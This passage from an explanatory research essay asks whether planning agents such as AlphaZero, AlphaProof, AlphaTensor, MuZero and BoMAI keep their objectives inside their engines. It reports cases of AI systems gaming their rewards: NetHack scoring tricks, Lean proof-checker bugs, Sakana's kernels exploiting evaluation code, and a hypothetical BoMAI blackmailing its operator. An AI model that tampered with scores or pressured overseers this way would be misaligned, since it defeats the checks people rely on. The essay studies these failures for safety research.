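- Any sufficiently accurate model that does link reward to outside effects of BoMAI's actions needs more memory than the true model.
- The room lets no information out while the door is closed.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. Among the better programs on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory, but Cohen and colleagues regard this only as a proof of concept. The results also apply to the long run, and in the conference version of the paper, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) give only informal arguments about the period before BoMAI settles on a safe model. They expect BoMAI to learn very early that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate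 plans.

BoMAI is also impossible to run, since it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. Even a practical version would be much less useful than an agent that can act freely. It couldn't run a data center or steer a robot. If it proposed a cancer treatment, the operator would have to reward the proposal before anyone could test it outside. BoMAI would therefore be rewarded for being convincing, and for being correct only as far as the operator could tell the difference. Operators could learn from a failed proposal and then, in a later episode, ask BoMAI for the best argument against the next one.

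The room doesn't confine the objective to the task, either. BoMAI could raise its reward within the episode by threatening the operator. The conference version considers this kind of blackmail but argues that the danger is probably not extreme, because BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. The design shows that a program could model the whole world without having a reason to seek power over it, though the program could still influence the operator.

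### What a reward over latent states requires

Unless the system is kept in a sealed room, the third view depends on writing a fixed reward over the states of a learned model. This was easy in the score register example because the model predicted board positions, and programmers know what those mean. To write a rule over MuZero's unlabeled latent states, programmers would first have to know that the states contain the feature they care about. If they wanted to reward MuZero for something new, such as leaving a certain piece untouched, they might find that its states don't represent that piece. Dreamer, which learns to reconstruct what it observes, is more likely to represent the piece.

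The programmer would then have to find the feature. Hibbard proposed giving the agent specifications, such as a person's name and photographs, and matching them to structures in the learned model, but left the matching to other algorithms. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps learning in case a match appears later. Decoding Dreamer's latent state into a picture and scoring the picture would avoid the search, but the reward would again depend on how things look, as it does for the agent with pictures taped to its lens.

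The model must also distinguish real objects from fakes. In the second grid, training to predict observations favors this, because the agent can clear its view later and keeping track of the real diamonds improves the model's predictions. If the fakes were permanent and no later observation could expose them, this training would not favor representing the difference.

Finally, the way the model encodes its beliefs has to stay the same. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a model that represents 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1). After retraining, it might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), and a fixed reward function would then encourage the opposite behavior. Developers could freeze the model, but it would stop learning. They could instead update the reward function whenever the model changes, but they would have to solve the matching problem again.

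Hibbard counts chess among the environments that programmers know completely, where they can write both the model and the utility function in advance. A fixed reward is therefore easiest to write for tasks that could have had a rules engine anyway. To write one for a model trained on web video, programmers would first have to work out what its latent states represent.

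## Are hand-written engines as closed as the rules they implement?

The argument that AlphaZero's goal stays within chess assumes that its rules engine is closed, so that nothing else in the computer affects the positions and scores it returns. The rules of chess meet this condition because they are an abstract definition. An engine is a program running on a physical machine, and it can fall short in four ways:

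- Its code permits things that the designers did not intend.
- It imitates another machine, including that machine's faults.
- Moves in the game can change the program that is running the game.
- Part of the score comes from a physical measurement.

### Code that permits more than its designers intended

Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which two teams of agents learned to play hide-and-seek in a playground simulated with MuJoCo, a hand-written physics engine. The playground had movable blocks, ramps and walls. At first it had no outer boundary, so the hiders, who had a head start, picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers then enclosed the area and penalized leaving it. Later, the seekers learned to climb from a ramp onto a box and "surf" on it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because agents could propel themselves without touching the ground. The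 hiders found that a ramp pushed into a corner at the right angle went through the wall, where the seekers couldn't use it.

Programmers can compare a chess engine with the official rulebook and call any difference a bug. Hide-and-seek in MuJoCo had no rulebook apart from its code, so for the agents, box surfing was as much a part of the game as running. It was a bug only in the sense that the designers hadn't intended it.

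Loopholes can also appear where two programs interact. Another team trained agents to control small armies in the video game StarCraft II, and their rewards rose as expected. But the agents had learned to move their units out of the area where the training software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in AI, a fairly competent player, then took over the fighting. The researchers removed the loophole by changing what happened at the boundary.

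In the dungeon game NetHack, the flaw was in the scoring code. One task required an agent to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down, but the code checked only whether the Oracle's symbol appeared next to the agent. The agent learned to stay on the first level and eat a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations. Monsters then changed their appearance at random every step, until one next to the agent looked like the Oracle. The agent's recorded success rate was 40%. This is reward tampering because the agent changed what the reward was computed from, though it used only legal NetHack moves.

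Earlier algorithms had not found this loophole, and the researchers suspect that theirs did because it explored more deeply. An engine in which weak programs have found no loopholes may therefore still have some that a stronger program would find. All these agents learned by trial and error, without planning. A planner that searched a copy of the same engine could find the same loopholes in its rollouts, perhaps sooner, since it could return to a promising state and try again. But the loopholes would only improve its result in the game, because each one led from one state of the game's software to another.

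### Proof checkers as rules engines

Formal logic, unlike hide-and-seek, has exact written rules. Lean is a language for stating theorems and writing proofs that a computer can check. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that uses Lean much as AlphaZero uses a chess engine. The state is a list of known facts and remaining goals. An action is a tactic, a text command that transforms the state, for example by splitting a goal in two. A neural network suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs, Lean carries out the tactics, and a tree search concentrates on the promising lines. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, so shorter proofs score higher. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical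 Olympiad.

Lean has a core program, the kernel, that checks finished proofs. The much larger body of software around it helps people build proofs, and lets them mark a gap with the word "sorry" and fill it in later. AlphaProof does something similar. When a proof splits into several goals, it works on each one separately and temporarily closes the others with a private axiom that can prove anything. A finished proof that contained this axiom would be worthless, so a separate run of standard Lean confirms that every proof AlphaProof finds relies on only three commonly accepted axioms.

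The computer still affects the search. AlphaProof stops any tactic that exceeds a time limit, so the same tactic might succeed on a fast machine and fail on a busy one. If two tactics lead to the same state, the search chooses which to keep partly by how long each took to run. Hubert and colleagues also capped the size of numbers in Lean to prevent runaway calculations. The five-in-a-row programs had no such protection, and a distant move used up their memory. These limits can change which proofs AlphaProof finds, but they can't make an invalid proof pass the final check.

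Other provers have relied on weaker checks. An early version of *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) reported a surprising result on PutnamBench, a set of undergraduate competition problems. The smaller of two language models solved 13 problems that the larger one did not. The smaller model often used certain facts about cardinal numbers, and the paper presented this as a skill it had discovered through reinforcement learning.

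The same pattern was later linked to a bug in Lean. The tactic "apply?" could leave a gap in a proof and still report success, without the usual warning. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), the bug affected versions of Lean before 4.20.0, and DeepSeek had used version 4.9.0. *Prover Agent* (2025) notes that a second version of the DeepSeek paper corrected the results. It also mentions a bug in the REPL, a program that passes proofs to Lean and returns its output.

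Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, tested the smaller DeepSeek model with a Monte Carlo tree search. Each node in their tree adds a step to a proof plan in ordinary language. The model rates the step from 0 to 1 and writes several complete proofs based on the plan. The search then adds the share of those proofs that Lean accepts to the rating. Afterwards, Vamshi and Yang asked Lean which axioms each accepted proof relied on, and removed any that depended on a hidden gap. They compared the search with plain sampling, in which the model simply writes the same number of proofs. These are the results for 659 PutnamBench problems:

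| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 11 |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 19 |

With 128 attempts, the audit removed 43% of the solutions from the search and 44% of those from sampling. With 32 attempts, it removed 41% and 31%, but these percentages are based on small counts from a single run. The search found more valid and more invalid proofs than sampling, in roughly the same proportion at the larger budget, and Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the invalid ones to the search. However, its design does lead it to return to invalid proofs that were accepted. With 32 attempts, it writes two proofs for each step, so one accepted proof raises the step's score by half a point whether or not the proof is valid.

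The tendency seems to come from the model's training, which gave a reward of 1 for every proof that passed verification. In Vamshi and Yang's audit, two other provers that had also learned by reinforcement learning produced no proofs that exploited a loophole, so *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* goes too far in concluding that provers trained with such a reward will exploit any loophole that increases it.

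Some proofs deliberately rely on more than the kernel. The Lean tactic "native_decide" accepts the result of running compiled code, so a fault in the compiler could produce a false theorem. AlphaProof's final check would reject such a proof because the tactic adds its own axiom.

A loophole in a proof checker such as Lean changes the task from proving a theorem to writing something the checker accepts. This matters a great deal to anyone who relies on the theorem, but the search still doesn't optimize for effects outside Lean.

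### Engines that imitate a machine

An emulator is a program that imitates another computer closely enough to run its software unchanged. Researchers usually run Atari games on an emulated Atari 2600, a console with 128 bytes of working memory. When a planner uses the emulator as its model, the model's state is the contents of the console's memory and processor, not a list of enemies and platforms. The same memory holds the score. If a sequence of joystick movements corrupts that memory, a perfect emulator reproduces the corruption exactly.

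A glitch is therefore an ordinary transition. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know what caused the Qbert bug, and their policy usually failed to trigger it from the varied starting conditions in test runs. A planner with an exact copy of a deterministic emulator could use a rollout to check whether a sequence of actions triggers the bug from the current state before trying it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* adds that Qbert's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug after decades of play. Programmers can list every variable in such an engine and still not know everything it can do.

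*First return, then explore* describes Go-Explore, a program that can search an emulator directly by saving its states, reloading promising ones and exploring from there. The research version of Montezuma's Revenge has a fault, absent from the original game, that stops a player on the last life from going on to the next level. Dying carried no penalty, so a variant of Go-Explore that learned a policy learned to save time by sacrificing lives. It often reached the level's final room on its last life, so the researchers ended each of this variant's games at the first death.

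They also repaired the score rollover at one million, and Go-Explore then beat the human record of 1.2 million. Toromanoff and colleagues found the same rollover in Asterix, Video Pinball and Defender. Their agent played Asterix almost perfectly, but its recorded scores rose to a million and then fluctuated between zero and a million, because the games ended at different points after the rollover.

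A planner searching the unrepaired emulator might respond differently. Suppose its score is 999,900 and the next target is worth 200 points. Hitting the target would roll the counter over to 100, and the software would record a reward of −999,800. Unless the planner could look far enough ahead to earn the points back, it would do better to stop scoring and stay just under a million.

A planner in an emulator can therefore have reason to corrupt the emulated Atari's memory, but no variable in the emulator represents the real computer that runs the emulator.

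### Moves that change the running program

Players can run arbitrary code in Super Mario World by using the controls to leave particular values in the console's memory, then triggering a glitch that makes the processor run those values as instructions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raises the possibility that an agent could use this bug to set its own score. Everitt and colleagues see no reason in principle why an advanced learning system couldn't discover such exploits, since people can see how they would raise the reward.

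Whether a planner could find the trick depends on two copies of the game, the one in which it plans and the one that it actually plays:

| Copy used for planning | Copy being played | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Has the flaw | Has the flaw | The search can find the trick, and it works |
| Has the flaw | Does not have the flaw | The search can find the trick, but it fails in play |
| Does not have the flaw | Has the flaw | The search cannot find the trick |

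In the score register example, the planner with a rules engine played for the draw because its engine had no fault. If its rollouts had run the faulty game program instead, about 70 of every 100 rollouts of the odd sequence would have returned a win and 30 a loss, for an average of +0.4. The planner would then have tampered with the register, even though it had learned nothing from data. An engine written from the rules, separately from the game program, is safer in this respect than a copy of that program because it is less likely to have the same flaw.

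A search that can find a trick may still be unlikely to find it. Suppose the Mario sequence needed 30 exact inputs, with ten choices for each, and no partial sequence raised the score. At AlphaZero's match speed of 60,000 positions per second, trying all 10³⁰ sequences would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ years. Nothing would guide the search toward the trick unless its network had learned about it elsewhere, for example from descriptions written by people. The Qbert bug was evidently much easier to trigger, since an evolutionary algorithm found it within hours.

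An emulator can also have flaws of its own that let a game change memory outside the emulated console. A rollout that triggered such a flaw would cause real damage on the planner's computer. The planner couldn't undo the damage by reloading a saved state, since saved states contain only the console's memory. Similarly, if the winning five-in-a-row program had planned by running an exact copy of an opponent's code on its own computer, trying the distant move could have exhausted that computer's memory. The program could have planned the crash only if the copy ran separately and another program reported the crash as a win.

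### Rewards measured on real hardware

Sometimes developers deliberately open the engine by measuring something in the physical world. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) did this in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* with AlphaTensor, a DeepMind program based on AlphaZero. Matrix multiplication combines two grids of numbers into a third, and computers use it constantly. A method that needs fewer multiplications of individual numbers can save time on large grids.

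AlphaTensor treats the search for such a method as a single-player game. For 4 × 4 grids, the starting position is a 16 × 16 × 16 array of numbers that describes the task. Each move subtracts a simple pattern, specified by three lists of small whole numbers, and lowers the score by one point. The player wins by reducing every number in the array to zero. The moves then describe a correct method, with one multiplication per move. AlphaTensor found a method with 47 multiplications for 4 × 4 grids in arithmetic modulo 2, where the previous record was 49. For multiplying a 4 × 5 grid by a 5 × 5 grid in ordinary arithmetic, it lowered the record from 80 to 76.

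So far this engine is as closed as chess. But Fawzi and colleagues also wanted methods that ran fast on particular chips, so they changed the reward to

r′ = r + λb,

where r is the original reward, b is minus the measured running time of the finished method, and λ sets how much speed matters. They measured the time on two kinds of chip, an Nvidia V100 and a Google TPU v2, with grids of 8,192 × 8,192 numbers. AlphaTensor had no information about either chip except these times.

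The resulting methods beat one of the fastest human designs, which uses the same number of multiplications. They needed more additions, but the compiler could combine these efficiently. Methods that AlphaTensor had found for one chip did not perform as well on the other, so the best move now depended on the physical chip. The search tree didn't change, and each move still led to an exactly computed array. Information about the chip entered through the reward, which the value network learned to predict.

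AlphaTensor could do very little with this opening. Each move was a choice of small whole numbers, and a finished game guaranteed a correct method, so no move could skip the work or alter the clock. It could benefit only from lucky timing measurements. If it timed 1,000 equally fast methods once each, and the measured speed-ups had a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, the one that measured fastest would look about 1.3 points faster than it was.

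Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) applied a similar approach to sorting with DeepMind's AlphaDev, described in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*. They treated the search for a better routine as another single-player game, and they too scored some of the results by running time on real hardware.

A search that can write arbitrary code has far more options. In February 2025, Sakana AI presented a system that combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The company reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over standard software, which outsiders could not confirm. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it avoid the check for correct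 answers in a number of cases. Import AI (2025) credits a Twitter user who had examined some of the kernels with the discovery.

Sakana's kernels ran as code that could interfere with the program evaluating them. AlphaTensor's moves could not do this because the test of correctness was part of its game. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* analyzed thousands of attempts by three leading models to optimize code, and it treats such exploits as a central failure mode of systems that improve code by running it.

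The most extreme case has no engine at all. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, by switching connections on a physical circuit board. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the pair left out capacitors, which such circuits normally need to keep time, and aimed for 25,000 cycles per second. One circuit scored almost perfectly without oscillating stably. It used the board's tracks as an antenna and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. The scoring rule sampled the output for only two milliseconds, and the waves were steady enough over that time to score well.

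A simulator of the board would have included radio waves only if a programmer had added them. On the real board, evolution could use radio waves without representing them, because it kept whatever scored well.

### Which failures widen the objective

If a chess engine allowed an illegal form of castling, AlphaZero would learn to play that slightly different game very well. The flaws in MuJoCo, StarCraft, NetHack and the software around Lean similarly make the coded game differ from the one the designers intended, and a planner optimizes for the coded one. The mismatch can spoil the result and even let the planner tamper with the score, but the objective still covers only the engine's own states.

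When the engine is an emulator or a copy of the program being played, its states include computer memory, so the planner's objective can cover changes to the program as well as moves in the game. That objective is still limited to what the engine reproduces, so the planner would have no reason to change the host computer unless the effects fed back into its rollouts or training.

Measured rewards create this kind of feedback. AlphaTensor could have an instrumental goal of making a chip finish sooner, according to the causal test of Everitt and colleagues, because its moves affect the running time, which affects its reward. The hypothetical operator who gave extra processors to whichever player castled would have had a similar effect on AlphaZero's training. In both cases the engine's transitions are exact, but its variables do not include the hardware.

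Which solutions the objective can reward depends on what the search can do. AlphaTensor could change only the order and number of arithmetic operations. Sakana's system could change memory its evaluator used, and Bird and Layzell's algorithm could exploit anything that affected the voltage on its board.

Time limits, memory limits and crash reports can also introduce measurements into an engine that otherwise has none. AlphaProof's preference for tactics that run quickly is a mild example. That preference would favor a tactic that could slow down other tactics while Lean was timing them, even though nothing in the logic refers to a clock.

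## What learned models have been found to encode

A hand-written engine contains a machine's faults if programmers built it to imitate the machine or copied the faulty program. A learned model could acquire the same faults without anyone intending it, because its training data come from the running software. A surprising prediction is an implementation quirk if a plan that relies on it works in the real program, and a model error if the plan fails. In the best-documented experiments, such plans failed.

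### Doom without fireballs

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained an agent entirely inside a learned imitation of a scene from Doom. The agent has to avoid fireballs that monsters shoot from the far side of a room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

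The world model consisted of two networks trained on recordings of random play. One compressed each screen into a short vector of numbers, and the other predicted the next vector and whether the agent would die. An evolutionary algorithm then improved a small controller, scoring it only by how long the agent survived inside this model.

In early experiments, the controller learned to move so that, in some games, the monsters never shot at all. If a fireball began to form, the controller's movements put it out. Neither strategy works in Doom itself. The controller received the predictor's internal state as an input, so it could learn which actions pushed that state towards one without fireballs. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this access to giving a player the game engine's entire memory. Dharna and colleagues remark that a model's blind spots become new laws of physics for an agent that trains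 inside it.

Ha and Schmidhuber made these tricks harder to find by adding randomness. The predictor gives a probability distribution over possible next vectors, and a setting called the temperature controls how randomly the program picks one. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game:

| Temperature | Steps survived in the learned game | Steps survived in Doom |
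|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

In Doom, with the model's temperature set to 0.10, the controller looked almost perfect in the model but did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which survives for about 210 steps. The controller didn't need a trick to do well in the model, because at this setting the monsters never shoot, whatever the agent does. At 1.15, the learned game was harder than the real one, and the controller solved the task, though results varied widely from game to game.

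The model failed to track the number of monsters, although the network that compressed the screens reproduced the detailed brick patterns on the side walls. In a car racing game, the same kind of network failed to reproduce road tiles that mattered for driving. A model that learns by reconstructing images could therefore reproduce a glitch that only affects how a game looks but miss a fault that decides its outcome.

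### MuZero's model away from familiar play

MuZero's model doesn't predict images, so its errors are harder to see. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured them by comparing the total discounted reward that the model predicted for a given sequence of actions with the total that the real environment returned. They trained 30 copies of MuZero on each of two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and 20 copies on the Atari game Breakout.

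MuZero's predictions over very short horizons were almost exact when the actions came from its current policy. The error grew with the horizon, even within the 5 or 10 steps for which the model was unrolled in training. He and colleagues then tried every possible sequence of a fixed length, eight actions for the pole and four for the other tasks. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose. In the two control tasks, models from early in training also gave inaccurate evaluations of the policies that the same copy of MuZero learned later.

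MuZero's learned model limits what a search can discover. To isolate the model's contribution, He and colleagues replaced the value network with random rollouts inside the model. They then ran the tree search with either MuZero's policy priors or equal priors for all actions. With equal priors, the search failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout. With the policy's priors, the search improved on the policy alone in the two control tasks, but by much less than a search with the true dynamics did. In Breakout, it did not improve on the policy.

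The priors help partly because they keep the search near actions that MuZero often takes, where the model is more accurate. They would also keep the search away from a real fault that MuZero had never used. If a move has a prior of 0.001 in an Atari search of 50 simulations, with c at 1.25, its exploration bonus never exceeds 1.25 × √50 × 0.001, or about 0.009. If untried moves start with a value of 0 on MuZero's scale from 0 to 1, and familiar moves average 0.5, the search never tries that move. Exploration noise in training could still lead MuZero to the fault.

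In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero models with a decoder, a network that turns a latent state back into a board or a screen. They trained one model each for Go on a 9 × 9 board, Gomoku (a form of five-in-a-row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. Training also shaped the latent states to reduce the decoder's errors, so it favored preserving the picture more than ordinary MuZero training does. The decoder did not consistently improve or worsen play.

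The decoded boards were accurate for positions like those in recent training games. The Atari screens had roughly the right outlines, but the ball was missing in Breakout and the ghosts were blurry in Ms. Pacman. The decoder did worse on positions from the start of training, which the finished program seldom reached. It added blurry stones to the boards and left out bricks and ghosts. Errors also built up as the model predicted further ahead. After 20 steps, the boards were blurry, and even the score on the Atari screens tended to blur.

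The learned model's search tree for Gomoku contained positions that cannot occur in a real game. In one, a player had put a stone on an occupied point. In another, play continued after Black had won, and White then also completed five in a row. The decoded boards for these positions were blurry, but the model still predicted a win for Black. Guei and colleagues also used the model to continue 500 recent games for 100 steps past their end, and the predicted result stayed accurate for about 10 steps.

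Errors in the model did not always make play worse. In Go, the model overestimated some values and underestimated others, so some of the error canceled out when the search averaged many values. Larger searches improved play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations per move, possibly because the errors accumulated.

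### Why an imperfect model always gets some comparison wrong

Better training might seem to be the answer, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that any remaining error usually leaves something to exploit. Let J_T(π) stand for the expected discounted return of a policy π under a transition model T. Two models T and T′ are exploitable, for a given reward function and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

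J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

Anyone who uses one model to choose between these two policies will make the wrong choice according to the other model. The paper proves that, if the set of policies includes all non-stationary policies, every pair of models is exploitable unless one of them values all policies equally or both rank all policies in the same order. A non-stationary policy can act differently in the same state depending on how many steps have passed.

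Most restrictions on the policies don't avoid this result. It still holds for any set of stationary policies that contains some policy and all sufficiently small variations on it. The proof is based on how a policy's value changes when the policy changes slightly. If some slight change raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other, the policies before and after the change are an exploitable pair. If no such change exists, the two models must rank all policies in the same order. Developers can't avoid the result by considering only good policies, because the theorem also covers the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best.

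An imperfect model is harmless, in the sense used here, if it never reverses the true ranking of two policies. For example, if the true ranking of three policies is A, B, C, a model that puts A first and assigns B and C equal value is imperfect but harmless. For reward functions, an earlier theorem guarantees that such an imperfect substitute exists for any finite set of policies, under mild conditions. The paper gives a counterexample to the corresponding claim about transition models.

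Rewards and transition probabilities affect a policy's value differently. The value is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often the policy earns it, so it changes in direct proportion to the rewards, which can be any numbers. Transition probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1, and changing one alters how often the policy reaches every later state. A particular model may still rank a short list of policies correctly. The paper leaves open what conditions would guarantee that such an imperfect model exists.

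These theorems count every reversal, however small. For larger ones, the paper requires each model to prefer its favorite by more than some amount ε, and calculates how far ahead a program can plan without any risk of this. With rewards between 0 and 1, the safe horizon is

H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

Here δ measures how far apart the models are. It is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities they give to the same group of next states. No reversal larger than ε is possible if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most H.

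For ε = 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ, so a model that is never off by more than 1% has a safe horizon of 11 steps. MuZero and DreamerV3 use a discount factor of 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps. For that horizon to be safe, δ would have to be below about 1 in 110,000. Even if ε is a tenth of the largest possible return, δ can be no more than about 1 in 3,000. Because δ measures the model's worst error, a single transition that the model gets completely wrong sets δ to 1 and cuts the safe horizon for ε = 1 to two steps. A given model may do much better than this bound, which applies only to tasks with finitely many states and actions.

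These results hold whether or not either model is learned. A hand-written engine is also a transition model, so it is exploitable unless it ranks policies as the real task does. An exact engine for a board game meets this condition because its transitions are those of the game. A physics engine simulating a real robot's surroundings doesn't, and according to the paper, controllers optimized in simulation routinely exploit its differences from real physics.

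The score register from the earlier example shows why a model with low exploitability may not confine its planner. If the bug works seven times in ten, the rules engine and the faulty program rank the odd sequence and the draw in opposite orders. That makes the pair of models exploitable, but the planner using the rules engine doesn't tamper. A learned model that predicted the overwrite correctly would rank the two plans as the real program does, and its planner would tamper. To make a model less exploitable, developers have to make it match the running program more closely, including its faults.

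### Detecting and repairing the errors

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often a longer search makes a plan worse. They tested published world models that predict compressed features of images. The planner samples 300 action sequences and keeps the 30 whose predicted results are closest to a picture of the goal. It then samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats this for 30 rounds.

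Tian and colleagues tested planning on a task called Wall, in which an agent has to go through a door between two rooms. After 11 rounds of search, the planner's current plan solved 56% of the 148 problems. This fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, although the model kept predicting that the plans were getting better. The final plan after 30 rounds failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. This rate was at least 14% in 7 of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner they tried. They found no reliable way to recognize the failing plans from the model's predictions, which is unsurprising, since the search had selected plans that the model predicted would succeed.

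The proposed remedy, the round-trip check, compares a plan's actions with the changes the model predicts. The models predict one state for every five actions, and two successive states reveal only the sum of the actions between them. A small network estimates that sum from the predicted states. If the planned actions add up to something else, the planner penalizes the plan based on the squared difference. The check raised success on Wall from 39% to 76%, but brought no significant gain for planners that seldom lost problems they had solved.

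Tian and colleagues also traced the errors on Wall to a mismatch in the training data. The images show the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions show it moving only one. The model learned both rates. It therefore predicted only half the true change in position for each action, and the search exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. When they trained the model further on corrected positions, success rose to 82%.

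This is the closest case in this literature to a planner exploiting a learned quirk, because the model had accurately learned a fault in its data. The plans failed because the simulator that carried them out didn't have that fault. If the evaluation had read the agent's position from the same faulty records, some of the plans might have succeeded.

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) repairs the model instead of the planner. A judge picks the more realistic of two imagined rollouts, and training then makes that rollout more probable under the model. The judge must ignore success, because a maze rollout that passes through a wall may reach the goal in three steps instead of seven, and someone picking the better performance might choose it. To save effort, RENEW starts its rollouts mostly in places where the predictions of several copies of the model differ.

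In 10 × 10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%. The same number of comparisons with randomly chosen starting points raised it to 93.2%. But when Bhamidipaty and colleagues used comparisons to train a model from scratch, with a program with access to the true transitions as the judge, the model needed about a million comparisons to match the accuracy it got from 1,000 ordinary transitions.

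The choice of judge could matter a great deal for confinement. A judge that checks rollouts against the running program would accept a real glitch, and training would keep it in the model. People who judge by common sense would probably reject a character that walks through a wall, even if the game allows it. Training on their comparisons could then remove the game's visible glitches along with the model's own errors. The model would match the program less accurately but come closer to the intended rules, as a hand-written engine does. People would have more trouble catching an overwritten score register, because the rollout might show only an ordinary win.

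### The search for learned quirks

There is much less evidence that learned models pick up real features of machines, and the clearest example is a delay that researchers added on purpose. *Prediction and Control with Temporal Segment Models* (2017) describes an experiment with a simulated robot arm in which each action took effect five steps after the program chose it. Policies trained with the paper's learned model did only slightly worse than they did without the delay, while policies trained with rival models generally failed. The paper's model had almost certainly captured the delay in some form, but allowing for a delay is just part of doing the task well.

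Physical robots have delays and oddities that nobody designed. In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) ran Dreamer on four robots without a simulator. A four-legged robot learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk within an hour. When the researchers began to push it over, it took another ten minutes to learn to withstand the pushes or get up quickly. A filter smoothed the robot's motor commands to protect the motors, so the training data included the filter's effects. On a robot arm, the gripper opened automatically above the correct bin, and the model could have learned this too.

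For these two robots, Wu and colleagues report how well the policies performed, which is only indirect evidence about what the model represented. The survey *World Models* cites their work as showing that the method still works despite noise and delays. The method could tolerate delays because the model predicts them, or because they are too short to matter.

More direct evidence comes from *NeuralOS*, a model of a computer desktop. Rivard, Sun and colleagues (2025) recorded Ubuntu desktops in 30-second clips and trained a network to predict the next screen from the mouse and keyboard input. Firefox could take up to 30 frames, or two seconds, to open, which is partly why they gave the network a memory to keep track of responses that had not yet appeared. To predict the screen correctly, the network had to learn something about how slowly the recorded machines responded.

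The network also retained information about folders that were no longer on the screen. Rivard and colleagues created a folder, closed the file manager and reopened it 256 frames later. The folder reappeared in 62% of these tests, while a folder appeared in only 2% of tests where none had been created. The network also drew the desktop's disk-space counter, although the number fluctuated, so it had at least an unreliable representation of disk space.

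NeuralOS learned what its recordings showed, even when it was not true of the recorded machines. When the recordings came only from an AI agent, the network learned to close a window as soon as the cursor approached the close button, without a click. Rivard and colleagues added recordings of random mouse and keyboard activity to correct this. They also spliced footage of Doom into some recordings, and the network learned to launch and play the game, though none of the machines had it installed. They did not use NeuralOS for planning, but they suggest it as a safe place to train agents that operate computers. An agent trained there could learn to rely on false features of the desktop as well as true ones.

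Neural networks that simulate games still have trouble with ordinary rules. *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (2024) describes a network that runs Doom in real time and tracks health and ammunition, though not exactly. *StatePlay* (2026) compares two learned simulators of a fighting game. One, ReactiveGWM, let a character keep attacking with no health left and, in another match, showed the losing player celebrating. The other, StatePlay, which explicitly tracks the game's variables, got both endings right. These comparisons cover the game's rules, so they don't show whether either simulator would reproduce a bug.

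None of these studies shows a planner using a learned model to find a real fault and gain reward from it. They mostly document model errors, which make plans fail, and a few ordinary features of machines, such as delays. This is weak evidence that learned quirks are rare. Researchers notice model errors because plans that rely on them fail as soon as they are tried, but a plan that relies on a real fault raises the score and can pass for progress, as happened when the StarCraft agents handed their armies over to the game's built-in AI.

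Researchers could look for learned quirks in software with real faults that affect the reward. Guei and colleagues mention that MuZero has applications outside games. One is video compression, where its environment is a working encoder whose designers may not know all its bugs. Atari games would allow a more controlled test, because researchers already know some of their faults. They could train one model on the version of Asterix whose score rolls over at a million and another on a repaired version. If only the first model predicted a huge loss near a million points, and its planner stopped scoring just short of that, the model would have learned a quirk and the planner would have acted on it. To predict the rollover, though, the model would have to track the score, and the displayed score was one of the details that blurred in the decoded Atari screens.

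## Does the goal of the search bind the whole trained system?

The argument that AlphaZero's goal stays within chess depends on the search deciding the move, but the search relies mostly on a network's estimates. A network can learn something slightly different from what its training rewarded. Alex Turner, who doubts that programs learn to pursue their reward, and the writer Gwern Branwen have argued online about whether AlphaZero as a whole pursues the engine's score.

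### Turner and Gwern on AlphaZero

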